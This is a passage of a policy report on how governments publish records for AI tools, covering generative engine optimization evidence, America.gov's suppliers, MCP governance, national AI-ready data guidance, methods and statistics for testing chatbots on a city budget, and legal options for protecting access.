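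Sellers of generative engine optimization (GEO) often promise gains of up to 40%. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026) reviewed 45 studies and traced the figure to the paper by Aggarwal and colleagues that named the practice. They gave GPT-3.5 the top five Google results for each of 10,000 queries. They then rewrote one of the five pages in nine ways and measured its share of the words in the answer, giving more weight to words near the top. The average share was 19.3% before rewriting. Adding quotations raised it to 27.2%, a relative gain of about 41%, while stuffing the page with keywords lowered it to 17.7%.

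Every page in this experiment was already among the five that the model received, so the result can't show that GEO helps a chatbot find a page. The shares add up to 100%, so a page can gain only if others lose. When the rewriting added citations, pages in fifth place gained 115% and pages in first place lost 30%.

There is little evidence that the gains carry over to other products. Aggarwal and colleagues repeated the test with 200 examples on Perplexity, a commercial AI search engine, and the best rewrite gained 22% on the same measure. But they uploaded the pages as files, so Perplexity didn't have to find them. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested the rewriting methods on more than 1,900 queries in six areas, including news, debates and video games, and checked whether the model cited a page earlier after the change. Most methods had little effect. A page's place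 in the list of search results mattered far more, and the gains shrank as more publishers adopted the same method.

There is also no good evidence that gains last. Martinez found no technique with a stable effect, over time and across products, on whether AI tools find a page or on what readers do next. In one of the studies Martinez covers, Schulte and colleagues followed four AI search engines for 45 days and compared the sources cited in their answers from day to day. At the overlap they found, two answers citing ten sources each would share only five or six. Repeating a question within 24 hours gave about the same variation, so most of it looks like chance. An agency that rewrites a page and sees a chatbot cite it once therefore has almost no evidence that the rewrite helped. The study used a small set of Swiss queries, and other questions may give steadier results.

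*Generative Engine Optimization* (Chen, 2025) found that AI search services also differ in how fresh their sources are and how much the wording of a question affects the results. All of them strongly favoured third-party sites over companies' own pages. Government sites may not be at the same disadvantage, since the Pew study of Google searches found them more common among the sources of AI summaries than among ordinary results.

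Much of GEO is unsuitable for records anyway. A clerk can't add quotations to an adopted budget, and the original experiment had few safeguards against adding false statistics. The zero-sum result also has different consequences for a government than for a shop, because a city page that gains a larger share of the answer may displace a newspaper's report on what the budget left out.

### America.gov and its suppliers

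America.gov, a chatbot that the White House launched on September 29, 2026, is the clearest case of a government putting particular AI companies between the public and its information. It answers questions from about 29,000 government websites and links to the official pages behind each answer. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, runs the site. According to *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026), Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok power it. *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website* (Scribner, 2026) notes that the site doesn't prominently identify the models.

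At present, America.gov only provides information, and people can still read the underlying websites directly or through another chatbot. Using two suppliers makes the government less dependent on either.

The greater risk will come when America.gov starts handling forms, applications and renewals, which it is due to do from 2027, according to *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026). Under the executive order that set up the site, OMB has until late December 2026 to tell agencies how to connect online services with more than 100,000 users a year, apart from IRS tax filing, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. If agencies use documented public APIs, other AI tools could connect the same way with a person's permission, but private links would give America.gov access that no other tool can match.

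Faster updates could give it a similar advantage. According to 鲍's Chinese-language report *特朗普推出AI政府门户America.gov*, changes to government websites appear on America.gov immediately. Another chatbot might give last month's passport fee because it used an old copy of the page. Agencies can narrow that gap by marking changes in their sitemaps for every crawler.

The launch also showed how much control a chatbot's operator has. On the first day the chatbot's answers about the 2020 election contradicted President Trump, and within hours it began refusing political questions. The operator can make such a change without editing any government pages. People can get around a refusal by reading the pages themselves, but if they rely on the chatbot they may not know what it left out.

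### Cheap contracts

Agencies can also buy AI tools for their own staff at nominal prices. GSA (2025) announced ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency in August 2025. Later that month, GSA (2025) added Google's Gemini for Government at $0.47 per agency through 2026. Neither agreement gives a company control of public records, but a records office will tend to convert and check its files with whatever tool it already has. If a discount ends after two years, the office may by then have built its routines around that tool.

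A supplier can also fall out of favour for reasons unrelated to how well its tools read records. In September 2026 the Pentagon still designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026). If an agency's only searchable records index ran on one company's product, a similar decision could force the agency to rebuild it.

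Federal agencies can avoid depending on one supplier by using USAi, a government platform that offers models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic through one API and includes evaluations for comparing them. GovCIO Media's *USAi Platform Breaks Down Barriers to AI for Federal Workforce* also lists Meta as a supplier.

### Who controls MCP

Official MCP servers, such as the one GPO is previewing, depend on a protocol that Anthropic released in November 2024 and controlled for the first year. In December 2025 Anthropic handed MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it had founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The new foundation is part of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, and its members include Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

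An agency that builds an MCP server is therefore not tied to Anthropic. It needs no company's permission, and competing vendors' chatbots can connect to the server. But the founding members were mostly technology companies, and the project's own maintainers kept control of technical decisions after the transfer, so public bodies have no guaranteed say in future versions. Each AI company also decides which servers its app recommends and how easily users can add others, so an official server could follow the specification and still be hard to reach from a popular chatbot.

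The best protection is to make the server a thin layer over a public API, as Mendoza and colleagues did. If the protocol changes or loses support, the agency has to replace only that layer. But their trials used only Claude, so other companies' models might use the same servers less accurately.

### A vendor's parser as the standard

The companies behind ParseBench-2 and OfficeQA Pro both sell parsers, but neither test is an example of an agency adopting a vendor's score as its standard.

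An agency could shape its records for one vendor's tools without noticing if it accepts any file that its own parser reads without an error. A parser that skips charts by default reports no error on a budget full of charts. A weak parser can also fail a page that most other tools read well, and the agency then pays to repair a file that had nothing wrong with it. A vendor that sells both the test and the repairs has a financial incentive to report faults.

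### How much is specific to one vendor?

Good publishing practice is largely the same for every tool, which removes much of the concern about shaping records for one vendor. Plain HTML, open formats, clear dates and documentation help every model, and they also help people who never use one. Much of Jordan and colleagues' advice on making services legible to chatbots is what a good web editor would have recommended in 2005, such as using consistent terms, keeping pages current and stating where and to whom a rule applies.

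In *C-SEO Bench*, rewriting a page for AI products achieved little, while ranking well in search results achieved a lot. Good titles and working links help a page rank well whichever product a resident uses, so an agency that does this ordinary work well has little to gain from tailoring the content of its records to one vendor's product.

The argument is much weaker on access. A well-documented CSV doesn't help a resident's chatbot if the city's firewall admits only Google's and OpenAI's crawlers. Good documentation doesn't prevent the city from giving one chatbot new figures a week early, or determine who holds a chatbot's logs. Some tables also need two versions, because column names such as "2026 > Grants" suit a program but make a printed table with forty columns tiresome to read.

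### Working safeguards

The agency should keep the master copy of each record in an open format, such as HTML for the budget document and CSV for its figures. Every other version, including the MCP server's answers and any Markdown for AI tools, should come from that copy automatically. Staff then need to correct an error only once, and the agency can drop a vendor without losing the record.

All readers should get the same data at the same time and on the same terms. Crawler limits should therefore be based on behaviour, such as requests per minute, rather than on a list of favoured companies. Equal terms can still include fees that reflect the cost of heavy use. The European Commission's proposal to let public bodies charge very large companies more would go beyond such fees, and its supporters could argue that identical terms favour the firms best able to exploit the data.

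Any record an official chatbot can retrieve should also be available through a documented API and, for people without AI tools, on an ordinary web page. Under 44 U.S.C. § 3506(d), US federal agencies may not set up exclusive distribution arrangements that interfere with timely and equitable public access, unless a statute specifically allows it. The EU's Open Data Directive also bans most exclusive arrangements. If a deal isn't formally exclusive but could restrict reuse by others, public bodies must publish its terms online at least two months before it takes effect. A private feed to one chatbot could fall under either law.

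This danger existed before AI. In the early 1990s, people mostly had to buy electronic copies of companies' Securities and Exchange Commission filings from commercial services. Carl Malamud, who later founded Public.Resource.org, put the filings online for free, and the commission took over publishing them in 1995.

Agencies should test records on models from several companies, including at least one *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run. Companies update their hosted models, sometimes without notice, so a drop in accuracy could come from a change to the model or to the agency's page. A downloaded model stays the same, so the agency can use it to tell which changed. The agency should repair a table that several models misread, but redesigning a record because only one model misreads it is rarely worthwhile.

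A contract rule that GSA proposed in June 2026 could make open-weight models harder to buy. Nvidia objects that the rule would pass duties down to developers who have no relationship with the government and can't fulfil them (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Nvidia sells the chips that run such models, so it has an interest in the outcome. An agency could probably still download a model and test its records on its own computers.

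Contracts for converting records should give the agency the right to export all transcripts, tags and metadata in open formats, both during the contract and when it ends. They should also let the agency publish its test results, which some software licences forbid.

Logs need more thought because privacy and accountability conflict. According to the privacy notice that 鲍 describes, America.gov's AI suppliers keep no questions or answers, though the site may store answers for up to two hours. This protects someone who asks about a disability benefit, but makes a wrong answer hard to investigate a month later. Sign-in adds another kind of log. Bureaucracy Times' *America.gov Is Anonymous Until It Isn't* (2026) notes that the executive order rules out a central system of records on Americans but leaves open what traces the shared federal login will keep.

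An agency can reduce the conflict by logging the pages the chatbot retrieved, the model version, the time and whether it refused to answer, but not the person's identity or exact words. It can also invite people to report wrong answers and include the text. The contract should make these logs the agency's property and set a date for deleting them. It shouldn't depend on access to the model's intermediate steps, since a contractors' group told GSA that its members can't always make AI developers disclose them. The agency doesn't need the developer's help to record which of its own pages the chatbot opened.

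## Publication standards for agencies and how to test them

Since 2025, several governments and a nonprofit have published advice on preparing datasets for AI tools. They agree on most of what an agency should do but say much less about how to tell whether it worked.

### What the proposals ask for

*Generative Artificial Intelligence and Open Data* (2025) is the U.S. Department of Commerce's guidance for its own public datasets, which number more than 150,000 and include the census and weather records. Commerce argues that data should be "machine-understandable", with its meaning and context attached, because machine-readable data is no longer enough when AI tools interpret it for people. Its best practices cover documentation, formats and metadata, distribution, licensing, and data quality. An office that followed them would publish a data dictionary and a list of known flaws with each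 dataset, give the dataset a permanent identifier, use one standard code for missing values, and offer both a download and an API.

Commerce also wants AI developers to prioritize its data over other sources. This makes sense for its own example, the population of Suitland, Maryland, because the Census Bureau is the authority on that. It is harder to defend when someone asks whether a department's figures are reliable.

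The advice came from 37 replies to a public consultation and from workshops with experts, and some of it now looks outdated. In *Future and AI-Ready Data Strategies*, Oderinwale and Longpre (2024) told the department that PDFs make it hard to extract text accurately, which later tests confirmed. They also wrote that computers can't easily process HTML, but in later experiments on tables, HTML did about as well as any other format.

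In *AI-Ready Data*, USAFacts, a nonpartisan group that explains government statistics to the public, says data should be accessible, understandable, accurate and open. Most of the details match Commerce's. The accuracy criterion goes further, because USAFacts wants each agency to define a good answer, publish test questions, regularly run AI models on them and tell developers about the errors. USAFacts also recommends putting explanations in labelled fields instead of footnotes, which would have kept the playground exclusion attached to the invented city's parks figure. Its call for APIs with "minimal rate limits" looks optimistic given the problems crawlers caused for Congress.gov.

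The UK government's *Guidelines and best practices for making government datasets ready for AI* (2026) has four pillars: technical design, quality of data and metadata, organisation, and legal and ethical compliance. Much of it concerns teams that build AI systems inside government, often on data they will never publish. Its advice on formats is confusing for a publisher because one passage recommends CSV, while another advises against it for complex or large-scale uses and prefers Parquet, an open format that compresses well and records the type of each column. Parquet helps with millions of rows, but a resident can't read it in a text editor, and a budget table gains almost nothing from it. The guidance also recommends storing text as *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent its meaning for search. Each embedding model produces its own numbers, so an agency that wants to stay vendor-neutral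 should treat embeddings as disposable copies of the text.

A short checklist can cover what every use of a city's budget requires, which is the unit, the year and the meaning of each column. The British guidance includes a self-assessment checklist but warns that no universal checklist can settle whether data is ready for AI, because readiness depends on the use. A fraud model, for example, needs individual transactions, while a published report needs totals. The warning is right for a team that knows its purpose, but a city that posts its budget can't know exactly which AI task the data will support, which is the first question on the British checklist.

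Japan's rules are the most specific. The Digital Agency's *An Effort to Code Rules for Machine Readability in Administrative Data* describes three levels, which a meeting of government ministries adopted on March 31, 2026. Level 1 is an Excel or CSV file with one table per sheet and one value per cell. At Level 2, numbers are stored as numbers and every column has a unique name. Level 3 adds units, definitions, an update history, and a long layout, such as a budget table with separate columns for year and fund.

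The city's original CSV, with its two rows of headings, would fail Level 2 because it has two columns called "General fund". An Excel version would also lose points for the merged cell over those columns. The agency's free checking tool, Harunobu, scores spreadsheets out of 100 and deducts 10 points for merged cells, according to 日本時事新聞's *デジタル庁の「Harunobu」、Excelの機械可読性を100点満点で採点 セル結合は10点減点* (2026). The scheme's weakness is that it doesn't require the unit until Level 3, so a file could meet the first two levels and still lead a chatbot to report a parks budget of $4,200.

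DCAT, the Data Catalog Vocabulary, is a World Wide Web Consortium standard for describing datasets in a catalogue. A simplified entry for the city's budget might look like this:

```
{
  "@type": "dcat:Dataset",
  "dct:title": "City budget 2027, including parks and libraries",
  "dct:publisher": "City budget office",
  "dct:issued": "2026-05-04",
  "dcat:distribution": [
    {"dct:title": "budget-2027.csv", "dcat:mediaType": "text/csv"},
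    {"dct:title": "budget-2027.pdf", "dcat:mediaType": "application/pdf"}
  ]
}
```

The entry separates the dataset from its *distributions*, the files that contain it, so software can identify the CSV and the PDF as two forms of one budget. Because catalogues share the vocabulary, a national portal can copy the city's entries without anyone retyping them. OMB's Memorandum M-25-05 relies on an American version of DCAT. The agency still needs a data dictionary, because DCAT does not describe individual columns and even a perfect entry can point to a file that doesn't state its units.

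Good catalogue entries seem to help AI tools find data. *Open data infrastructure in the age of generative AI* (2026), a slide presentation by the London nonprofit Open Data Institute, reports a test with 7,000 datasets from the EU's data portal and 20,000 search queries. Models that relied on memory couldn't find the right dataset, and models that could search did better when the metadata was good. But a model wrote the queries from that same metadata, which made the search easier than it would be with queries in residents' own words.

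### Do agencies follow the advice?

The evidence is thin and mostly discouraging. Commerce labelled its guidelines "Version 1" and promised updates, but its list of best practices has no deadlines or targets. The Census Bureau, part of the department, has since released an MCP server, which is consistent with the guidelines but doesn't show that they caused the release.

The Open Data Institute (ODI) found that by April 2024 Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that AI developers use for training, held 13,556 pages from data.gov.uk, Britain's national data portal. But models cited the portal's statistics correctly in only 5 of 195 test queries. The institute blames formats that AI can't readily use, and notes that Common Crawl's scraper doesn't fully support DCAT, the cataloguing standard. An agency can therefore follow the standard and its data can still be missing from a model's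 training data.

Those figures predate the British guidance, but the problems have been hard to fix. The Stack's *Why AI agents are ignoring government data* describes an experiment in which agents looked for crime statistics. An important Home Office dataset on data.gov.uk dated from 2018. A newer version existed, but the official statistics API didn't offer it, and the agents turned to less reliable websites. Rules about columns or file types would not have caught this, because the old file may have been well made.

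The government has since gone beyond guidance by instructing departments, in a June 2026 policy, to improve documentation and metadata, according to THINK Digital Partners' *Government orders departments to treat data as a strategic asset* (2026). The Government Digital Service (GDS) and the National Archives have also run a pilot. GDS's *Data maturity* (2026) reports early evidence that MCP significantly improved AI output, and GDS plans to study it further in the next phase.

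Japan started from a low base, scoring 0.39 on the OECD's 2025 measure of how open governments are by default, against an average of 0.59. The rules are too recent to have affected that score. Japan has an unusually good way to track progress, because Harunobu is on GitHub and anyone can run it on a ministry's spreadsheets. If a journalist scored the same hundred files every six months, the public would know whether the rules were working. The score would cover only form, since a program can confirm that a unit is present but not that it is correct.

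### A standard that outsiders can check

A much narrower American proposal would have Congress require every agency to publish a log of the requests it receives, and it avoids vague terms such as "comprehensive context". The proposal comes from the FOIA Advisory Committee, a panel of agency officials and outside experts attached to the National Archives. The committee's *Statutory Reform Subcommittee Final Report and Recommendations* records that the recommendation passed 13–0, with three abstentions, on April 2, 2026.

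Each log would have at least 13 fields:

- the tracking number, subject, status and result of the request
- the dates on which the agency received and resolved it
- the requester's name, unless they want their own file, and any organisation they mention
- the exemptions the agency cited
- the fee category, whether the requester sought a fee waiver, whether the agency granted it, and the fee charged

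Agencies would post the log in a machine-readable format every quarter, or twice a year if they receive fewer than 100 requests annually, and send a copy to the Justice Department for FOIA.gov. A short program could check compliance by counting the columns, looking for blanks and comparing the posting date with the deadline. It couldn't tell whether the entries were true, and it would pass an agency that wrote "records" in every subject field.

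The logs would also help to answer a question in the debate about bulk requests, which is whether posting contracts reduces them. With names and organisations in a standard form, anyone could count how many requests a company such as SmartProcure sends before and after an agency starts posting its contracts. But publishing names could also let a reporter's rivals see what the reporter is looking into.

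In 2018 the committee recommended promoting the logs as a best practice, and in 2022 it recommended that agencies publish 14 fields. Most agencies now post some kind of log, but the logs have no standard form. This time the committee wants interim milestones, progress reports and consequences for agencies that don't comply.

Enforcement would depend partly on the courts. Two federal appeals courts have held that a judge can order an agency to post records for everyone, while the appeals court in Washington, D.C., lets judges order release only to the person who sued. About 65% of new FOIA suits in 2025 were filed in the trial court it oversees. The committee therefore also asked Congress to confirm that judges can order publication. Without that change, a log law could be hard to enforce where most requesters sue, even if compliance were easy to check.

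### A checklist for one record

The proposals overlap enough to combine into one list of steps for a record that an agency is about to publish. The steps are in the order staff would do them. In the last column, "experiment" means that researchers measured how well AI tools performed with and without something close to the step.

| Step | Who recommends it | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Remove details the law withholds, and mark each gap with a code | Commerce, USAFacts, Japan | Judgement, after real leaks |
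| 2. Publish text and data files, not only scans | All four | Experiment: models read tables better as text than as images |
| 3. Put one table in each file, with one row of unique column names | Commerce, Japan | Partly experiment: models do worse on nested headings, but the tests compared different tables |
| 4. Give the unit, the period and the status, such as "proposed" | All four | Judgement: Zurich's successful system had field descriptions, but nobody tested it without them |
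| 5. Add a title, publisher, dates and description, and list the record in a catalogue | Commerce, USAFacts, UK | Experiment, with questions that may favour good metadata |
| 6. Put the record on a page that opens without scripts and admits tools acting for a user | Commerce, USAFacts | Partly experiment: AI tools failed on two script-built sites, but nobody rebuilt the sites to compare |
| 7. Offer a download, and an API if people query the data often | Commerce, USAFacts, UK | Experiment for heavily used data, judgement for a small table |
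| 8. Keep each version at a permanent address and list the changes | All four | Judgement |
| 9. State the terms of reuse | Commerce, USAFacts, UK | Judgement |
| 10. Test the record with questions, and repeat after changes | Commerce, USAFacts | Judgement |

The evidence for a step doesn't always match its importance. No experiment supports step 4, but a missing unit can make an answer wrong by a factor of a thousand, and adding it takes a clerk a few minutes. Step 9 is meant to let people reuse the data without asking a lawyer, and can't make an answer more accurate. A town with one free afternoon should make sure step 1 is complete, do steps 2 to 4 for its budget, and leave the API for later.

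### Writing the test

Suppose a city wants to know whether its new budget CSV is better than its old PDF. Someone who knows the budget writes 200 questions and takes the answers from the master copy, and a colleague checks them. The questions should resemble what residents ask and include some that the record can't answer.

| Question | Correct answer | What it tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How much will parks and recreation get in 2027? | $4.2 million, proposed | Unit and status |
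| How much more is that than in 2026? | $250,000 | Calculation |
| Does parks or libraries rely more on grants in 2027? | Parks | Several cells at once |
| How much will the city spend on building playgrounds? | This record doesn't say | Willingness to say so |

The tester gives each tool the file and asks every question in a new conversation, so that one answer can't influence the next. Asking the same questions without the file shows which answers the tool can give without it. The tester can also change some figures in a private copy of the file. If a tool given that copy reports the real parks budget instead of the altered one, its answer didn't come from the file.

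The tester marks each answer as right, wrong or no answer. If the record can't answer a question, saying so counts as right. Wrong answers are counted separately from non-answers because a wrong figure does more harm than no answer. The tester also has to decide beforehand whether "$4.2 million" without the word "proposed" counts as right.

### 150 right answers against 184

Suppose one chatbot produces these results:

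| File | Right | Wrong | No answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PDF | 150 | 30 | 20 |
| CSV | 184 | 10 | 6 |

The scores are 75% for the PDF and 92% for the CSV. With another 200 questions of the same kind, both would come out slightly different. The usual estimate of that uncertainty is a 95% interval:

score ± 1.96 × √(score × (1 − score) ÷ number of questions)

For the PDF, the square root is about 0.031, so the interval is 75% plus or minus 6 points, or about 69% to 81%. For the CSV, the interval is about 88% to 96%. The intervals are far apart, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to luck in choosing the questions.

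Because the chatbot answered the same questions from both files, the tester can also compare the results question by question. Suppose the chatbot got 39 questions right only from the CSV and 5 right only from the PDF. If the files were equally good, those 44 questions should split roughly evenly, and a split this lopsided would happen by chance less than once in a million tests.

The calculation assumes that each question is separate evidence, which is often false. If the 200 questions covered 20 tables, and the ten questions about each table always succeeded or failed together, the test would contain only 20 independent results. The PDF's interval would widen to between 56% and 94%. Spreading questions across many tables therefore gives a more precise estimate than asking many questions about one. Asking each question three times can reveal inconsistent answers, but it doesn't add questions,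 so it shouldn't narrow the interval.

A small town that writes only 20 questions would get the same wide interval. It could still detect the worst faults, such as a missing unit or an unreadable page, because they tend to ruin a large share of the answers.

The result shows only that this chatbot answers these questions better from the CSV. All 200 questions concern figures. The answer to a question about why the library budget rose may appear only in the PDF's text, so the city should keep both files. If the city added a data dictionary at the same time as the CSV, the test can't show which of them helped. The city can avoid this by changing one thing at a time. It should also withhold about 50 questions from the staff who edit the file, so that they improve the record and not just its score on familiar questions.

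### Bad record or bad tool?

One chatbot can't answer this. In the earlier experiment on uploaded files, one company's product mishandled CSV files that held all the information, and anyone who tested only that product would have blamed the files. The city therefore needs several tools, and the pattern might look like this:

| Tool | Right from the PDF | Right from the CSV |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 150 | 184 |
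| B | 141 | 181 |
| C | 179 | 186 |
| D | 118 | 121 |

Tool D does badly with both files, and changing the budget is unlikely to help. Tools A and B have trouble only with the PDF. Tool C reads the PDF nearly as well as the CSV, which shows that the PDF contains the answers. The city should still repair the PDF rather than blame Tools A and B, because they make up half of the tools tested.

Results for individual questions are more informative than the totals. If all four tools get a question wrong from the PDF and right from the CSV, the PDF page is probably the cause, and someone should check that table. If they all get it wrong from both files, the answer key may be wrong, or the record may be ambiguous, for instance about whether parks spending includes playgrounds.

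To test whether a tool can find the file, the tester asks the same questions again with web search on and without supplying the file. If a tool scores 184 when given the CSV and 60 when it has to search for it, the file is readable and the problem lies in the catalogue entry, the site's crawler rules or the search engine.

Tools also change between tests. GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant for its main website, improved its accuracy from 76% to 90%, which the team credits to its data scientists and advances in the underlying models, according to *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). A department that had rewritten its web pages during the same months could easily have credited the improvement to the rewriting. To avoid this mistake, the city should retest the old file whenever it tests a new one, and include a downloaded model that never changes among its tools.

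### A real test: CitizenQuery

*The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published test of this kind. The researchers collected 2,781 pages from gov.uk and had a Qwen model use them to write questions, in the style of people asking for advice on forums such as Reddit, and expected answers. This produced 22,066 question-and-answer pairs on subjects such as benefits, tax and childcare. They tested eleven models on up to 7,355 of the pairs.

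Scoring begins by setting aside answers in which the model declined to help. Another model then breaks each remaining answer into claims and checks them against the facts in the expected answer. If the expected answer has 10 facts and a chatbot makes 15 claims, 9 of which match, its precision is 9 out of 15, or 0.6, and its recall is 9 out of 10, or 0.9. The final score is their harmonic mean, 0.72. Leaving out facts or adding unsupported claims lowers the score.

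Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest average, 0.87. ChatGPT 5.2 averaged 0.81, but its median was 0.96, so its typical answer was nearly perfect and a minority were very poor. Without example answers in the prompt, no model declined more than 1.4% of the questions. The refusal-detection software mislabelled about 0.7% of valid answers as refusals, so most of those rates could be noise.

The method has weaknesses that a city should avoid. Three people checked only 100 of the pairs. The small Llama model that judged the answers was also one of the eleven models tested, and it seems to have been lenient. Claude Haiku 4.5's answers contained on average about 17 more claims than the expected answers, and a score of 0.87 would be almost impossible unless the judge accepted many of the extra claims. The test also counts a reply that only corrects a mistaken assumption as a refusal, though that reply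 would help a resident who thinks the proposed budget is final more than a figure would.

CitizenQuery also can't show whether gov.uk's pages are easy for models to read, because Majithia and colleagues gave the models neither the pages nor a search tool, so the scores measure what the models remember. Commerce advises against relying on what AI tools remember for statistics and recommends that the tools retrieve the current data instead.

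A city could adapt the method at little cost by using software the researchers released, which generates question-answer pairs from a public website. A clerk could check 200 pairs in a day or two. Each tool would then answer every question twice, first from memory and then with the city's page provided. If the second score is no higher than the first, either the tool could already answer without the page or the page isn't helping. The city could tell which by asking about figures published that week.

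## Should the law count access through AI tools?

A city would probably break no law even if every chatbot tested misread its budget. Lawmakers could change that by protecting access through AI tools as they protect access on paper or by download. Few people have argued for or against this specific protection, so most of the arguments come from related disputes about backlogs, bulk requests and what counts as a record.

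### The case for counting it

A right to records means little to people who can't use them with the tools they have. Congress accepted a version of this argument in 1996, when it let requesters choose electronic formats, and paper originals have become rarer since. According to *FOIA's Future* (Baron and Wilczek, 2026), federal agencies have had to manage new records electronically since June 2024. An agency that releases one of those records as a scan has usually taken an extra step to make the scan.

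Some people need AI tools more than others. A resident who reads little English may get nothing from a 400-page budget without one. Downard (2026), in *Right-To-Know In PA During The Age Of AI*, reports that generative AI can open Pennsylvania's records process to people with no legal training, though it also burdens governments with requests. Zable and Verhulst think data portals built for people browsing by hand may become obsolete, but they describe a trend and don't propose a new right.

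The best reply is that the 1996 change only let people choose among formats the agency could readily produce. It didn't promise that a requester's software would give the right answer. Most residents with a chatbot can open the PDF and read page 212 themselves, which a blind resident can't do if the PDF is a scan. The case for protection is much stronger for people who can't read a record without a tool than for people who just prefer to use one. But an agency can't tell the two groups apart, because it sees only a request for a file.

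### The objections

The most basic objection is that agencies owe their duty to people, not to private products. Some legislators want to write a similar distinction into records law. A New Jersey bill would ban all commercial records requests, according to the Brechner Freedom of Information Project's *Brechner News* (2026), though the same proposal failed in the previous session. In Pennsylvania, Senator Tracy Pennycuick sponsored a bill that could become a way to curb "malicious use" of AI, after local reports of requests for building addresses and opening hours.

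A resident who asks a chatbot about parks has little in common with a company that sends 180,000 requests a year. The resident wants information and uses the chatbot only to request it. Screen readers are also private products, and the law protects the people who use them without creating obligations to the companies that make them.

Another objection is that better tools will make format matter less. This is already partly true, since Gemini's score on clean government tables rose by more than eight points within five months. Lawmakers are slow, so a rule about scans could be out of date by the time it takes effect. But no tool can recover what a file leaves out, such as the unit of a figure. The objection therefore applies to rules about file types, but hardly at all to rules about units, dates and definitions.

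The cost objection is the strongest, because many of the offices that would do the work are shrinking. The FOIA Advisory Committee's *Final Report and Recommendations* (2026) cites a study of 25 federal departments and agencies in which FOIA staffing fell by 16% while backlogs grew by 27%. The Department of Education had lost 54% of its FOIA staff.

Supporters can reply that conversion costs less than seven cents a page and that exporting a spreadsheet costs almost nothing. But staff have to check the transcripts, and the time they spend on an old minute book leaves them less time to help people waiting for files.

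The last objection is that an agency shouldn't be held responsible for a chatbot's mistake, because it doesn't control the model. A law could hold the agency responsible only for the condition of its record. But if a lawsuit could be based on a chatbot's answer, a judge would still need evidence in every case of whether the record or the tool was at fault, and a town sued over one wrong sentence would have to pay someone to produce that evidence. This is a good reason to keep chatbot answers out of the law altogether, even if the law covers the record itself.

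### Leaving the law as it is

Suppose the invented city has three records that are hard for software to read. Its 1931 tax ledger is 600 handwritten pages, posted as scans. Staff keep the budget in Excel but post it as a PDF. The restaurant inspection site makes every visitor pass a test that automated readers fail.

Current law works best for the budget. In many places a resident willing to wait can request the workbook itself. A federal requester who keeps receiving PDFs might be able to go further, because courts have recognised "practice claims" since 1988. The *Journal of Civic Information*'s "FOIA 60th anniversary special issues feature top research" (2026) describes these as suits over an agency's pattern of conduct instead of a single document. Its example is a persistent backlog, so a suit about formats would stretch the idea.

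An agency can probably leave an old handwritten ledger as it is. Records laws generally don't require agencies to create records, and a transcript of the ledger looks more like a new record than a converted one.

The inspection site stays closed to bots unless someone wins a constitutional argument, which the South Carolina branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, came close to doing. The state's courts prohibited *scraping*, or automated collection, from their online index of filings and blocked it by technical means. Lawyers who broke the terms of use could face discipline, according to Regulatory Oversight's *South Carolina Judge Rules NAACP Public Records Scraping Case May Proceed* (2023). The NAACP wanted the filings to find tenants facing eviction. Looking up cases one at a time was too slow, because a tenant who doesn't ask for a hearing within ten days can lose by default.

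The NAACP sued in March 2022, arguing that the ban violated the First Amendment. In January 2023 Judge Mary Geiger Lewis let the case proceed, deciding only that the claim was plausible. The court administration later settled and agreed to supply past eviction records and timely access to new ones, according to the ACLU of South Carolina, which helped to bring the case. Neither the ruling nor the settlement, which sets no precedent, established the broader right of access that the plaintiffs' lawyers describe.

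The case is also a fair test of the concern that combining scattered records could harm privacy, because a landlord could use the list that helps a tenants' group find people in trouble to avoid those same people.

Leaving the law alone costs agencies nothing new. Readers pay instead, by converting files themselves, waiting for a copy or suing.

### Structured formats for listed records

Legislators could instead list classes of record that agencies must publish as structured data, as the EU does for its high-value datasets. The proposed American log of FOIA requests, with its 13 fixed fields, is a small example. Alexander Howard, an open-government advocate, wanted it to go further. In reply to OGIS's *Request for Comments from February 2026 Draft Recommendation*, he asked for a standard schema, like the one the Treasury had to create for federal spending data under a 2014 law, and for guidance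 telling agencies to stop posting the logs as PDFs. (OGIS is the National Archives office that mediates FOIA disputes.)

The FOIA Advisory Committee has also suggested classes of records that Congress might add to FOIA's publication duties, including budget documents, significant contracts and inspector general reports. It did not formally recommend this or specify a format for each class. Its recommendation on court-ordered publication would first give an agency a chance to fix the fault. That procedure would suit a format duty, since a town that posted a file in the wrong format could correct it quickly without a lawyer.

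Under this option the city has to post its budget as a CSV or something equivalent. This takes little work because the data are already in Excel, and most of the effort is writing the data dictionary once. The ledger is not on the list, so the city does not have to change it. The inspection site could remain a problem, because a well-made CSV behind a firewall would satisfy a rule that mentions only the format. Legislators would also have to require that software be able to download the file.

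The list is the weak point because it would leave out most letters and reports, and agencies with something to hide would lobby to keep classes of records off it.

Costs fall further if agencies plan for publication when they buy their systems. Cuillier (2026), in *Big Ideas in Freedom of Information*, collected proposals from two sessions at a transparency conference in March. One speaker recommended a Connecticut law that builds public access into information systems when agencies buy them. A group of experts proposed that different places use common templates for forms such as police reports. Each proposal was only a sentence or two long, and nobody had estimated the costs, but changing a contract before signing it is usually cheaper than converting the system's output for ten years.

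### A rule that common tools must read the record

The most ambitious option is to require that common AI tools can read a record accurately. This directly addresses what residents care about, without writing any particular file type into law. As tools improve, more old files would meet the standard without being changed.

Compliance with a legal accuracy standard would be hard to prove. Suppose the law required 90% accuracy. The CSV's 92% in the earlier test wouldn't be enough, because the interval around it reaches down to about 88%. Raising the lower end to 90% would take about 700 independent questions, and few towns could write that many about one budget.

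Whether a file passed would often depend on which tools were used to test it. In the same test, the best tool was one question short of 90% on the PDF, and the worst failed badly even on the CSV. Both files would fail if the law required every common tool to succeed. If only the best tool had to succeed, the PDF would nearly pass, even though the other tools read it badly. Naming approved tools in a regulation would also favour their makers.

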